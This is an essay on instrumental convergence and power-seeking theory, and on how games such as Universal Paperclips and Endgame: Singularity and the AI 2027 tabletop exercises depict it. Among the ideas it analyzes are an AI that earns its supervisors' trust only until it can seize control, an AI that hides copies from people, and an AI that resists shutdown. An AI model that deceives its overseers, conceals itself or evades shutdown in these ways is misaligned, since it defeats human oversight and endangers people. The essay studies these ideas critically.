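# What games and fiction teach about instrumental convergence, and where they mislead

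## What is instrumental convergence?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give agents the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and gathering resources. The claim comes from work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where it is one of the main reasons to expect trouble from a very capable AI even if nobody gave it a harmful aim. Outside that field, people have mostly met the idea in games, films and stories, such as those about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. These works get some of the reasoning right and some of it wrong, and telling the two apart requires a fairly exact statement of the idea.

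In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about results, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its final goal is what it wants as an end in itself. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. Someone who buys a plane ticket, for example, usually wants it only to get to another city. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, uses this example to prevent a common misreading. An AI would need no special urge to survive, just as a traveller needs no inborn urge to buy tickets. It would only have to plan, and to take into account that its plans fail if it is gone.

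Most lists of convergent goals include staying in operation, because an agent that stops existing can do no more for its final goal. They also include keeping that goal unchanged, because an agent given a new goal would stop working for its current one. The other common entries are acquiring matter, energy, money and computing power, and improving planning and technology, all of which help with almost any goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to the way drivers headed for all sorts of places nearly all stop for fuel.

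### From a proof to paperclips

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early example, which *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) retells from a standard textbook. He imagined an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs faster. Its goal has nothing to do with the Earth or people, but searching for proofs takes computation, which requires hardware and energy, and the Earth is the nearest large supply of both.

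The more famous example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Bostrom (2003) describes it in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One says that artificial minds need not have human motives, and adds that such a machine would resist any attempt to alter its goal. In the other, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The browser game Universal Paperclips starts from the same premise. Minsky's example illustrates convergence slightly more clearly, because his machine wants only one proof and needs the planet purely as a means. Paperclips are themselves made of matter, so a reader may think the trouble lies in wanting a lot of objects.

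In the same paper, Bostrom also argues that an agent has reason to keep its goals, and he presents this as reassuring. If an agent's top goal is X, changing itself to want Y makes X less likely, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly has a reason to stay friendly. The argument applies equally to one that starts out wanting paperclips.

Minsky and Bostrom each gave an example, but the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) made a general claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show the same few "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the seemingly harmless example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. It will also try to copy itself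 onto other machines and take resources, eventually behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro allowed for unusual exceptions, mostly involving goals. For example, an agent might deliberately acquire a desire for revenge and let its rivals see it, to deter them.

The name and standard definition come from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He dislikes calling them "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns, for example, without having a drive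 to do so.

Bostrom's version of the thesis also has more qualifications than most retellings. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that cannot easily turn raw matter into something useful may find that gathering more is not worth the effort, and one that arrives after rivals have taken everything in reach may have nothing left to gather. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as its goal survives.

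### What the orthogonality thesis adds

Bostrom's 2012 paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, which popular accounts often conflate with instrumental convergence. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom claims that such minds are possible, not that all of them would be easy to build.

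Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are separate claims. Orthogonality implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily become wise and kind. Convergence implies that even a machine with a silly goal, such as counting grains of sand, might not leave people alone, because it could use more computers and would have a reason to guard against interference. Either claim could be true without the other. If every intelligent mind turned out to be benevolent, those minds would still need energy. It is also possible that goals vary freely but have no useful means in common.

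### Two doors

A small calculation shows the strength of the claim better than any of the stories. An agent has to choose between two doors. Door A leads to one outcome, and door B leads to three others, from which the agent can pick its favorite. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we can treat the values it places on the four outcomes as independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the favorite is behind door B 75% of the time.

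If A is shutdown and B is staying on, this example is a simple version of the argument that most agents will try to preserve themselves. The observer has predicted what most agents will do without knowing what any of them wants. If B led to nine outcomes, the share of agents choosing it would rise to 90%, and with ninety-nine outcomes it would rise to 99%.

Now suppose that going through B costs the agent an amount c, in the same units as the values. B is then the better choice only if the best of its three outcomes beats A's outcome by more than c. Call the best of the three m. Its probability density is 3m², and for any m above c the chance that A's value lies below m − c is simply m − c. Integrating the product of the two from c to 1 gives the probability that B is the better door:

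3/4 − c + c⁴/4

At c = 0.2, B is the better door for 55% of agents, and at c = 0.3, for 45%. The share falls to half when the cost is just above 0.25, which is the average gap between the best of three random values and a single one. Adding outcomes behind B raises the share, but once the cost reaches 0.5, A is better for most agents no matter how many outcomes B has.

So the argument has force where an agent gives up little to gain power, and much of the disagreement about convergence is about how much it would have to give up. Bostrom's superintelligence gives up very little, because once it has launched a single self-copying space probe, the probes do the rest. He notes that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources for ever to recheck its count, provided that it gave up nothing by doing so. Critics think agents would have to give up more. Benson-Tilsen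 and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent goals too, so that intelligent systems would have to become ethical. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's mathematical model, agents do trade and cooperate, but only while that brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means. The reply is fair, but it also means that taking resources can be the worse option when the opponent can defend itself or the agent cares about its victims.

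### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. The best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and the philosopher Thorstad (2026) sets it out in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and later rewards count for less. Power is the agent's average ability to collect future reward, given uncertainty about what the rewards are. The result concerns all the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, at least as many shuffles give more power to the first state as to the second. Under a further condition on which states the agent can reach, the same holds for which move is optimal. Models of this type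 usually represent shutdown as one state that leads only back to itself, so in this sense "most" reward functions favour avoiding it.

The same counting applies to the two doors. Across all the ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, the best outcome is behind door B three times out of four. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the approach to agents that, like real trained systems, fall well short of optimal.

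Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they show what people want them to show. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separated two claims in Bostrom's definition, that power would raise the chances of reaching a wide range of goals and that agents will actually pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they do not prove it.

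Two of Thorstad's other objections concern the counting of states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Then either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. The example of the doors has the same weakness. If the three outcomes behind B are really one outcome under three names, the odds are even.

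The other objection, which Thorstad develops in the 2026 paper, is to the shuffling itself. An agent acts on its own values, so one that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many shuffled versions of it would have refused. The theorem applies to real machines only if training produces goals in something like the way a random draw would, and developers do not choose goals at random. This seems the most serious of the objections, though it is weaker if training is unreliable and developers cannot tell which goals they have produced.

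The fullest reply so far, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is partial. It replaces the grid of states with a decision tree and considers how agents with random final goals choose among its branches. If one branch offers everything that another offers and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to take the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent will almost certainly take it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because an agent that stays on can usually still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been shut down. The Dreamland objection does not apply to this version, which compares what the branches contain instead of counting states.

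Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and that it then often makes no sense to rank the options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects the idea to predict behaviour best for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly chosen desires and finds narrower tendencies, including biases towards keeping one's desires and towards leaving less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open but doubts that disempowering humanity would do so, since a world with fewer agents to deal with may offer fewer options.

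### Replacing the goal

Readers can judge a game or a film without this mathematics. Arbital's test for a supposed convergent strategy is whether it would help four very different superintelligences: one that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds, one that keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible, and one that builds a happy civilization across the galaxies. All four can use more matter and energy. Even the button-presser could use them to build a fortress around its button and store energy for repairs.

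The same procedure works on an invented AI. We replace its final goal with another and check whether its intermediate steps stay the same. Omohundro's chess robot passes easily, because it would have the same reasons to stay on and find more computers if it wanted to play checkers or cure a disease. A robot that kills its maker out of resentment fails, because the killing would have no point if the robot wanted to prove a theorem instead. But if the maker was reaching for the off switch, the robot might still kill under the new goal, so we have to consider the situation as well as the act.

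The step must also be better than the alternatives. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. A story in which an AI seizes a power station must make it believable that seizing is better than buying, asking or waiting, under both the old goal and the new one. The replacement goals should also go beyond those of maximizers, agents that always prefer more of some quantity. They should include a small goal, such as the 32 paperclips, and one that gives weight to the people in the way. If the AI's conduct makes sense only for a maximizer that cares about nobody, the story shows something about that kind of agent and much less about agents in general.

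## What does the game Universal Paperclips get right and wrong?

In the browser game Universal Paperclips, the player is an AI whose job is to make paperclips. Frank Lantz, a game designer who directed the Game Center at New York University, took the premise from Bostrom's thought experiment and released the game for free in October 2017. Two million people played it, according to *2017*, a post in the blog series 50 Years of Text Games. It is a "clicker" or "incremental" game, a genre in which a number goes up and the player spends some of it to make it go up faster. The game has hardly any pictures, only a page of buttons and counters, and new ones appear as the AI grows.

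Nearly every button in the game shows what it requires and what it does, and players have listed the buttons on the Universal Paperclips Wiki. This makes the game easy to test. We can go through the AI's steps in order, name the instrumental goal behind each, and ask whether an AI with a different final goal would take the same step.

### Earning trust

At first the player makes clips one at a time by clicking. Each clip uses an inch of wire and sells for about 25 cents. The income pays for more wire, advertising, and "AutoClippers", which make clips without clicking. The instrumental goal is money, and it passes the test easily, because an AI that wanted to make staples or cure a disease would also have things to buy. Convergence is about general kinds of means, such as money and equipment, rather than particular machines, so it doesn't matter that an AutoClipper wouldn't help cure a disease.

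After 2,000 clips, a counter labelled "trust" appears. The AI's human supervisors grant trust, and each point lets the AI add a processor or a unit of memory. These produce the "operations" that the AI spends on most later improvements. This is the cognitive enhancement on Bostrom's list, and it passes the test at least as well as money does, because an AI searching for a proof would have even more use for processors than an AI that bends wire.

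Making clips earns trust, but more and more slowly. The thresholds are 3,000 clips, then 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on, each the sum of the two before it, so each point of trust takes about 1.6 times as many clips as the last. The takeover requires 100 points. A player who relied on clips alone would need about 6 × 10²³ clips, millions of times what players have made even when they are well into converting the Earth.

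So the player looks for other ways to please the supervisors. One project is named Coherent Extrapolated Volition, after Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It unlocks four good deeds. Curing male baldness earns 20 points of trust, solving global warming 15, achieving world peace 12 and curing cancer 10. Together they supply 57 of the 100 points. Near the end the player can also give the supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so ten gifts come to about $511 million.

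This is probably the most instructive part of the game. The cures work and the peace is real, but as an essay in Vice points out, they matter to the player only because they earn trust. An AI that wanted staples would do the same four deeds for the same reason, and an AI that cared about people would do them for their own sake. Supervisors who judged by the deeds could not tell these AIs apart until the AI stopped needing their approval, which happens in the game at 100 points.

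### Releasing the drones

The AI spends 70,000 operations developing "HypnoDrones", which the game describes as flying brand ambassadors. They do nothing until the player spends 100 trust to release them. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, records that the screen then flashes and a message announces that all of Earth's resources are now available for making clips. Another message reads "Full autonomy obtained." Money, customers and trust disappear from the page.

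Releasing the HypnoDrones serves the AI's instrumental goal of gaining freedom from interference and access to everything people own. Before the release, public demand limited how many clips the AI could sell, and so how much wire it could buy. Schmalzer describes humanity as both a tool and a barrier for the AI, and the release removes the barrier once the AI no longer needs people as a tool.

Whether an AI would have reason to release the HypnoDrones depends on its goal. An AI that wanted staples, or the longest possible list of prime numbers, would have the same reason to release them as the game's paperclip maker. One that wanted to earn as much money as possible might hypnotize its customers, but it would have a reason to keep them alive and buying. One that gave weight to people's lives would not release the drones. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips would have finished in the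 first minute, before it could buy an AutoClipper. The takeover therefore makes sense for agents that need a lot of matter for their goals and have no concern for the people in the way. The AI in the game is one of these, and the player can't try the others.

### Why 39,000 years takes an afternoon

With people out of the way, the AI begins to take the planet apart. Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms power everything. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a screen from this stage. It shows 5.9 octillion grams of matter left (5.9 × 10²⁷, close to the real mass of the Earth), and the drones are gathering 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. If that rate stayed the same, the matter would last for

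5.9 × 10²⁷ g ÷ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ g/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² s ≈ 39,000 years

Players finish the whole game in hours. HackerNoon's *How AI Could Destroy the Universe with Paperclips* gives its writer's time as 4 hours and 5 minutes.

The explanation is reinvestment, as the same screen shows. The player has made 97.7 quadrillion clips but has only 16.8 quadrillion unused. Nearly all of the other 83% or so has gone into factories, drones and solar farms, which the AI builds out of paperclips. The next factory takes 22 quadrillion clips to build. The 18 existing factories make 1.3 quadrillion clips a second in total, so one more would make back that many clips in about five minutes if wire and power kept up. Thousands of years' worth of matter is still in the ground, so anyone who wants the most clips in the end should buy the factory.

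Upgrades speed this up further. The player in this screen has 3,356 drones, and at 5,000 an upgrade becomes available that makes every drone a thousand times as effective. That alone would cut the 39,000 years to 39. With 50,000 drones, the remaining matter would last about two and a half years. A further project then makes each new drone multiply the output of the whole flock.

Players of Universal Paperclips work out for themselves why an agent would acquire resources, usually without noticing, each time they put off making clips to build something that will make more of them later. A story that only describes resource acquisition can make it look like greed. Players would reason in much the same way if the goal were to make staples or find prime numbers. But the reasoning also depends on how much the agent wants and how soon. An AI would not build the factory if it had to deliver its clips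 within five minutes or already had enough.

The growth isn't smooth, either. Vice's writer describes running out of wire with no money to buy more, and raising demand so far above supply that income fell. A player who picks the wrong upgrades may have to leave the game running for days. These bottlenecks are a strength of the game. Accounts of the paperclip maximizer often go from one factory to the whole planet in a sentence, but the player has to find out at each stage which resource is limiting the others.

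### Probes and drifters

When the Earth is used up, the AI launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. The player divides a limited number of points among the probes' abilities, which include speed and exploration to bring in new matter, self-copying, protection from dust and radiation, and later combat. All of these would help with almost any goal on a cosmic scale. The points are again called trust, but now the AI grants it to the probes. Probes with more trust work better, but they are also more likely to undergo value drift, which in the game means they stop pursuing paperclips.

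A screen from late in the game, shown in 50 Years of Text Games, lists 77.6 octillion probes descended from the 2,385 the player launched, the equivalent of about 85 doublings. Hazards have destroyed 8.8 octillion and combat 1.16 octillion. Another 5.9 octillion, about one in thirteen, have drifted. These probes, called Drifters, start a war once there are a million of them.

This stage illustrates the instrumental goal of preserving one's final goal, including in one's copies. An AI that wanted staples would have the same goal, since it would also lose by filling the galaxy with probes that wanted something else. The stage also puts the player in the position the human supervisors were in earlier, having to hand over power to get results without being sure what the recipients will do with it. This lets the player feel the supervisor's side of the AI control problem in a way that most explanations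 do not.

The war is poor evidence about AI because it was included to give the game an opponent. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, an essay on later debates about AI, Lantz calls the player the villain and says that the Drifters, if anyone, are the heroes. He adds that this isn't a moral claim and that the conflict came from the practical demands of design, because "stories need antagonists, games need conflict". Humanity had given up too easily to fill that role, so it went to the Drifters, the AI's own offspring.

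A real maximizer would probably handle value drift differently. The wiki lists projects that protect probes from hazards and enemies, but the only one that stops drift is free and appears at the end, after the war. Bostrom's argument about keeping goals implies that an AI should want that protection before it launches the first probe. The AI could compare each copy of its software with the original, so it might be able to keep errors very rare.

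Lantz's essay also paraphrases a more basic objection by the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the paperclip maximizer a "cartoonish extreme" because he cannot imagine an evolutionary setting that would favor one. The objection has some force in the game, because a probe that drifted towards copying itself and stopped making clips would leave more descendants than a loyal one, and after 85 doublings even a small advantage would become large. But selection needs variation, so the objection is much weaker if the AI can copy its goal almost perfectly and starts with no rivals. The game falls between these cases, since many probes drift but the loyal side nearly always wins.

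### The last paperclips

Once all other matter has become clips, the player gets a message from the Emperor of Drift. The Emperor says that the Drifters have lost, but that the AI has also run out of matter and therefore of purpose. The Drifters offer it exile in a new universe, where it can start again.

A player who accepts starts over with a small bonus, such as 10% more demand for clips. Vice's writer thinks this breaks the rule that an agent should protect its goal, because the AI abandons its current task so that it will still have a task. Whether it breaks the rule depends on which clips the goal covers. If clips in the next universe count, the AI should accept, since it gives up a few scraps and gets another universe of raw material. If only clips in this universe count, it should refuse.

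A player who refuses has only the AI itself left to turn into paperclips. The player dismantles the probes, then the drones, the factories, the processors and finally the memory, until only the original button and about a hundred inches of wire remain. The player clicks until the wire is gone, and the counter stops at about 30 septendecillion paperclips (3 × 10⁵⁵).

The ending separates final from instrumental goals more clearly than any other part of the game. The AI destroys itself to make a few more clips, after the player has spent hours protecting and enlarging its computing power. Until then, a player could naturally conclude that the AI values power and its own survival for their own sake. Arbital's claim that an AI would need no special urge to survive is hard to picture in the abstract, but here the player acts it out by pressing the buttons.

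Self-destruction correctly fails the goal-replacement test. In Arbital's example, an AI whose goal is to keep a button pressed for as long as possible would never take itself apart, because it would still have a button to guard. Survival is useful as long as the agent has something left to do, and nearly every goal other than turning all matter into one product leaves something to do. Even a real paperclip maximizer might keep a computer to check its count.

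### What playing adds to reading

Lantz wanted players to experience this from the inside. When the game came out, he told GamesBeat (*This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*) that a game like this gives "direct, first-hand experience" of ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal. He also said that people have little natural feeling for exponential growth, and that a good clicker game lets them handle it directly. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), he added that the player is an intelligent human being and is still "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal".

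The game illustrates the orthogonality thesis. A player who is still awake at two in the morning, adjusting the ratio of harvester drones to wire drones, knows the goal is silly but pursues it no less cleverly. This is a partial counterexample to many people's expectation that a brilliant mind would see how silly it was to devote itself to paperclips. Yudkowsky praised the game in Wired for giving people a sense of how a mind utterly unlike a human one would experience things.

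The comparison between a player and a maximizer is limited because people play for enjoyment. For them the clips are closer to an instrumental goal, and they quit when the game stops being fun. A maximizer would want the clips for their own sake and would have no reason to get bored. Lantz was counting on this difference. He told Y Combinator that he wanted players to become absorbed in the game, then step back and wonder what else in their lives was like it.

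The absorption could also come from watching numbers rise. Schmalzer compares it to the "machine zone", slot-machine gamblers' term for the trance in which their worries and even their bodies seem to fade away. Cookie Clicker, a 2013 game about baking cookies that has nothing to do with AI, had the same effect. So being unable to stop playing doesn't show that someone understands how a maximizer reasons. Players' decisions are better evidence, because someone who cures cancer to gain trust, or holds back the drones until they are ready, has worked out an instrumental goal without anyone explaining what one is.

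Schmalzer notes that the game's page displays only what is useful for making clips. It has a counter for wire but none for people, before or after the takeover. The AI never expresses dislike of anyone, and many players probably don't notice until some time later that the human race is gone.

### What the game leaves out

Universal Paperclips offers the player no way forward except growth. No project lets the AI settle for a certain number of clips, ask the supervisors what they want the clips for, or leave half the planet alone. A player can decline to buy the next upgrade, but then nothing new happens, so the player has almost no alternatives to compare it with. The game also removes almost all the downside of taking power, which decided the example of the two doors. The 100 trust that the player spends on releasing the drones would be worthless a second later anyway, and the release cannot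 fail. An AI that might fail, and expected its makers to shut it down if it did, could do better by continuing to earn their trust.

The game also gives players an exact goal, shown as a counter at the top of the page, so they can hardly avoid seeing the story as one about an AI that someone told to make paperclips. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about rationality and AI, notes that many people understand the original thought experiment this way, but says its lesson was about an AI that ended up with a pointless goal although its makers had tried to give it a different one.

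Humanity also "basically goes down without a fight", in Lantz's words. Yudkowsky thought the game got this right. In the same Wired article, he pointed out that the AI does not release the drones before it is ready, and that there is no long war with the humans because the AI is too smart to start one. That seems correct, within limits, because an AI that could hypnotize everyone at once would be foolish to begin by sending robots into the streets, as AIs in films often do.

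But the game skips the difficult part of getting to that point. The player just clicks a button, and never learns how the AI tested mass hypnosis without anyone noticing, or why the supervisors took half a billion dollars from the machine they were supervising. Whether a real AI could take over depends on the answers to questions like these, so the game can show why an AI of this sort would want to take over, but not whether it could.

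*Bostrom's Basilisk*, a critical review on the art website Rhizome, finds the scenario remote and questions whether such a capable AI would still misread its makers' intentions. The game answers this well, perhaps by accident, by showing that an AI can know what people intend without caring about it. Its AI understands people well enough to cure their diseases and settle their wars, and uses that understanding to get what it wants. The review also questions whether the AI would wipe people out when it could put them to work. This is a fairer point, and the first stage of the game supports it, since people are useful there as customers and supervisors. The game then assumes that drones can do everything people can do, and that people are worth more as wire. That may be true for an AI far beyond human ability, but it would often be false for a less advanced one.

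### Do players learn any of this?

No study seems to have measured what people learn about AI from playing. Schmalzer's article interprets the game and includes no data on players. Some reviewers wrote about AI, but others saw a parody of addictive games or a picture of capitalism, and Rhizome called the thought experiment behind the game a horror story about accumulation. Alberto Roldán, a filmmaker who was working on an adaptation, thought of today's technology billionaires when he saw the gifts to the supervisors, according to a New Yorker passage in the comments under Jayson_Virissimo's *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019). All of these people write or make films for a living, so their reactions are a poor guide to what two million players thought.

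Cow Clicker, a game in the same genre, is a discouraging precedent. The game designer Ian Bogost made it in 2010 to show how empty Facebook games were, and it let players click on a cow once every six hours. Schmalzer reports that more than 50,000 people played it within a few months, and that many of them sincerely enjoyed the clicking and missed the satire.

Researchers could measure the effect without much difficulty by asking people, before and after playing, what an AI with a quite different goal would do, and comparing them with a group that played Cookie Clicker instead. If the players had learned only that paperclip machines are dangerous, their answers about the other AI would not change. When the Y Combinator interviewer asked Lantz whether the average player takes such lessons away, he replied that he might be describing "something that's not really happening", but that it was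 what he wanted to happen.

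## What do other games teach about an AI that gathers resources?

In Endgame: Singularity, a free strategy game first released in 2005, the player is an AI that came into being by accident and has to hide its existence from people. Hiding takes up much of the player's effort, whereas the AI in Universal Paperclips never has to hide what it is doing. Libregamewiki's *Endgame* describes how the AI works for money, builds computing facilities, and uses them to earn more or to research new technology. It wins by learning how to leave the physical world.

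### The price of secrecy

The news media, scientists, the authorities and the general public each have some chance of discovering each facility. When one of these groups does, the AI loses the facility and that group grows more suspicious. The game ends if suspicion gets too high or the AI has no computers left to run on. Some of the research only makes the AI harder to find, so it uses money and computing time that could have gone into growth.

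Spreading across many computers has a price too. Suppose that each facility has a 10% chance of discovery in a given month, independently of the others. (The figure is only an illustration.) An AI with one facility then has a 10% chance of losing everything that month. If it has ten, the chance of losing them all is one in ten billion, but the chance that people discover at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

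So copies protect the AI against one piece of bad luck, but they also make it likely that somebody will learn the AI exists. If that person searches for the other copies, the discoveries are no longer independent, and the first figure greatly overstates how safe the ten facilities are.

Money and computers pass the goal-replacement test in Endgame: Singularity as easily as they did in Universal Paperclips. Secrecy passes only if people would destroy the AI on discovering it. An AI that wanted to prove a theorem would then have the same reason to hide, but hiding would be a waste of effort if people would gladly lend it a data center. Endgame: Singularity makes secrecy necessary by giving the player no way to introduce the AI to anyone or offer a trade. The AI in Universal Paperclips faces the opposite situation and spends the first part of the game openly earning people's trust. A real AI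 would have to judge which of the two situations it was in.

### Two AI opponents

More often, the AI is the player's enemy. Horizon Zero Dawn (2017) takes place about a thousand years after military robots wiped out life on Earth. The robots could build more of themselves and turn living matter into fuel. One swarm stopped obeying orders, and its manufacturer had left no way to override it. The swarm consumed the biosphere in less than a year and a half.

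A robot army with any other mission would also need fuel, and could usually do with more robots, so gathering resources passes the test. Eating the biosphere is harder to justify, because the step must also be better than the alternatives. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning that much plant matter would release roughly 2.1 × 10²² joules. Sunlight brings about 9.4 × 10¹⁶ joules to the Earth's surface every second, so it delivers the same amount of energy in

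2.1 × 10²² J ÷ 9.4 × 10¹⁶ J/s ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵ s ≈ 2.6 days

Solar panels covering 1% of the surface and capturing a fifth of the light would collect that much energy in about three and a half years, and would keep collecting it afterward. A swarm with a long-term plan would build panels. In the middle of a war, it might still eat the nearest forest, since panels take time to build and a robot can't carry many of them.

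But the robots do not seem to weigh any of this. They are dangerous because engineers gave them the ability to eat and multiply, and nobody can switch them off. That makes them more like locusts than like Bostrom's superintelligence, which works out what would serve its goal.

The game's better example of convergence is GAIA, an AI that scientists build before life dies out, to bring it back. Like the swarm, GAIA needs energy and raw materials, and it sets up factories that make great numbers of machines, in its case to clean the air, water and soil. Both fill the world with robots, though their effects on living things are nearly opposite. A player who remembers only the swarm could easily think that building robots on that scale is a sign of a bad goal.

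System Shock (1994) has a more traditional villain in SHODAN, the AI that runs a space station. A hacker working for a corrupt executive removes its ethical restrictions, and it comes to believe it is a god. It turns the crew into mutants and cyborgs, tries to fire the station's mining laser at Earth, and later tries to copy itself into Earth's computer networks.

Some of this would make sense for almost any goal. An AI that wanted to make staples would gain from controlling the station's doors and cameras, and a copy on Earth would keep it going if the station were lost. Using the laser on cities would rarely help, because they contain computers, factories and power stations that the AI could use. It would make sense only if people on Earth were about to attack and the AI had no quieter way to stop them. The speeches about the player's insignificance wouldn't help at all. They also warn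 the player that SHODAN is watching, which a staple maker would have reason to hide.

The story also does not explain why removing SHODAN's ethics would make it want to be a god. Without ethics, an AI assigned to run a station might run it ruthlessly, but it would not necessarily want worship. SHODAN wants power as a final goal, whereas the paperclip maker wants it only to make paperclips and dismantles its own processors once they stop being useful.

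### When people play the companies and governments

Researchers have also built games to explore how people might handle advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A session lasts four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed, and that people playing online tended to lose interest or answer their email.

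*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilize the game's world, even before anyone had built a radically transformative AI. The best systems needed so much computing power that a few teams ended up with most of the influence, while governments and the public kept having to catch up with the effects of the previous generation of AI. Players made international agreements but had trouble sustaining them.

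None of the usual teams plays an AI, so these games can't show what an AI would want. They do show something close to instrumental convergence among people. A company that wants profit and a government that wants security have different final goals, but both have reason to seek computing power and a lead over their rivals. The evidence is fairly weak, because it rests on what facilitators noticed and remembered, and the players knew they had come to a game about an AI race. Teams also have little to do for five hours besides respond to their rivals, whom they might have ignored in real life.

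In the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, a player takes the role of the AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) say that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people helped shape *AI 2027*, their scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. The team now runs an exercise based on the finished scenario. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session with a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

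Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would choose its own preservation over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. This priority came from the dice, not from reasoning about another goal, so the session could show what an AI with that priority might do and how people might respond, but not whether AIs with other goals would converge on it.

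*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a participant's account of another session, held in Washington. The AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to shut down AI worldwide and unplugged the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them against it. They lost, but they did not play out the defeat. In a discussion at the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find some way to win. In Endgame: Singularity, the AI also starts out hiding on a few computers, but it can easily lose.

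The outcome also varies with what the humans do. In one session, the US government took the danger seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was cautious and competent but had too little computing power and influence to bring the United States into a deal, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions are too few to separate the effect of the governments from that of the AI's goals, because the AI player draws new goals each time from a range that includes good, bad and mixed ones.

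The exercises are also somewhat circular. They helped shape the scenario, and the scenario now sets the speed of AI progress in the exercises, so players who find that events move too fast for them have not tested whether AI will develop that quickly. The same team used tabletop exercises again for a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026). A center at the think tank RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, and describes them as tools for preparing decision-makers. That seems the right use for all these exercises. A government can learn from them that it has no plan for unplugging a data center, but not how likely it is to need one.

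### Why strategy games reward expansion

Players of strategy games get a lot of practice in gathering resources. Many of these games are called "4X", for "explore, expand, exploit, exterminate". In the 4X series Civilization, a player can win by conquest, by launching a spaceship or in several other ways, and nearly every route begins with founding cities. This looks like a neat demonstration of instrumental convergence, since the goals differ but the first steps are the same.

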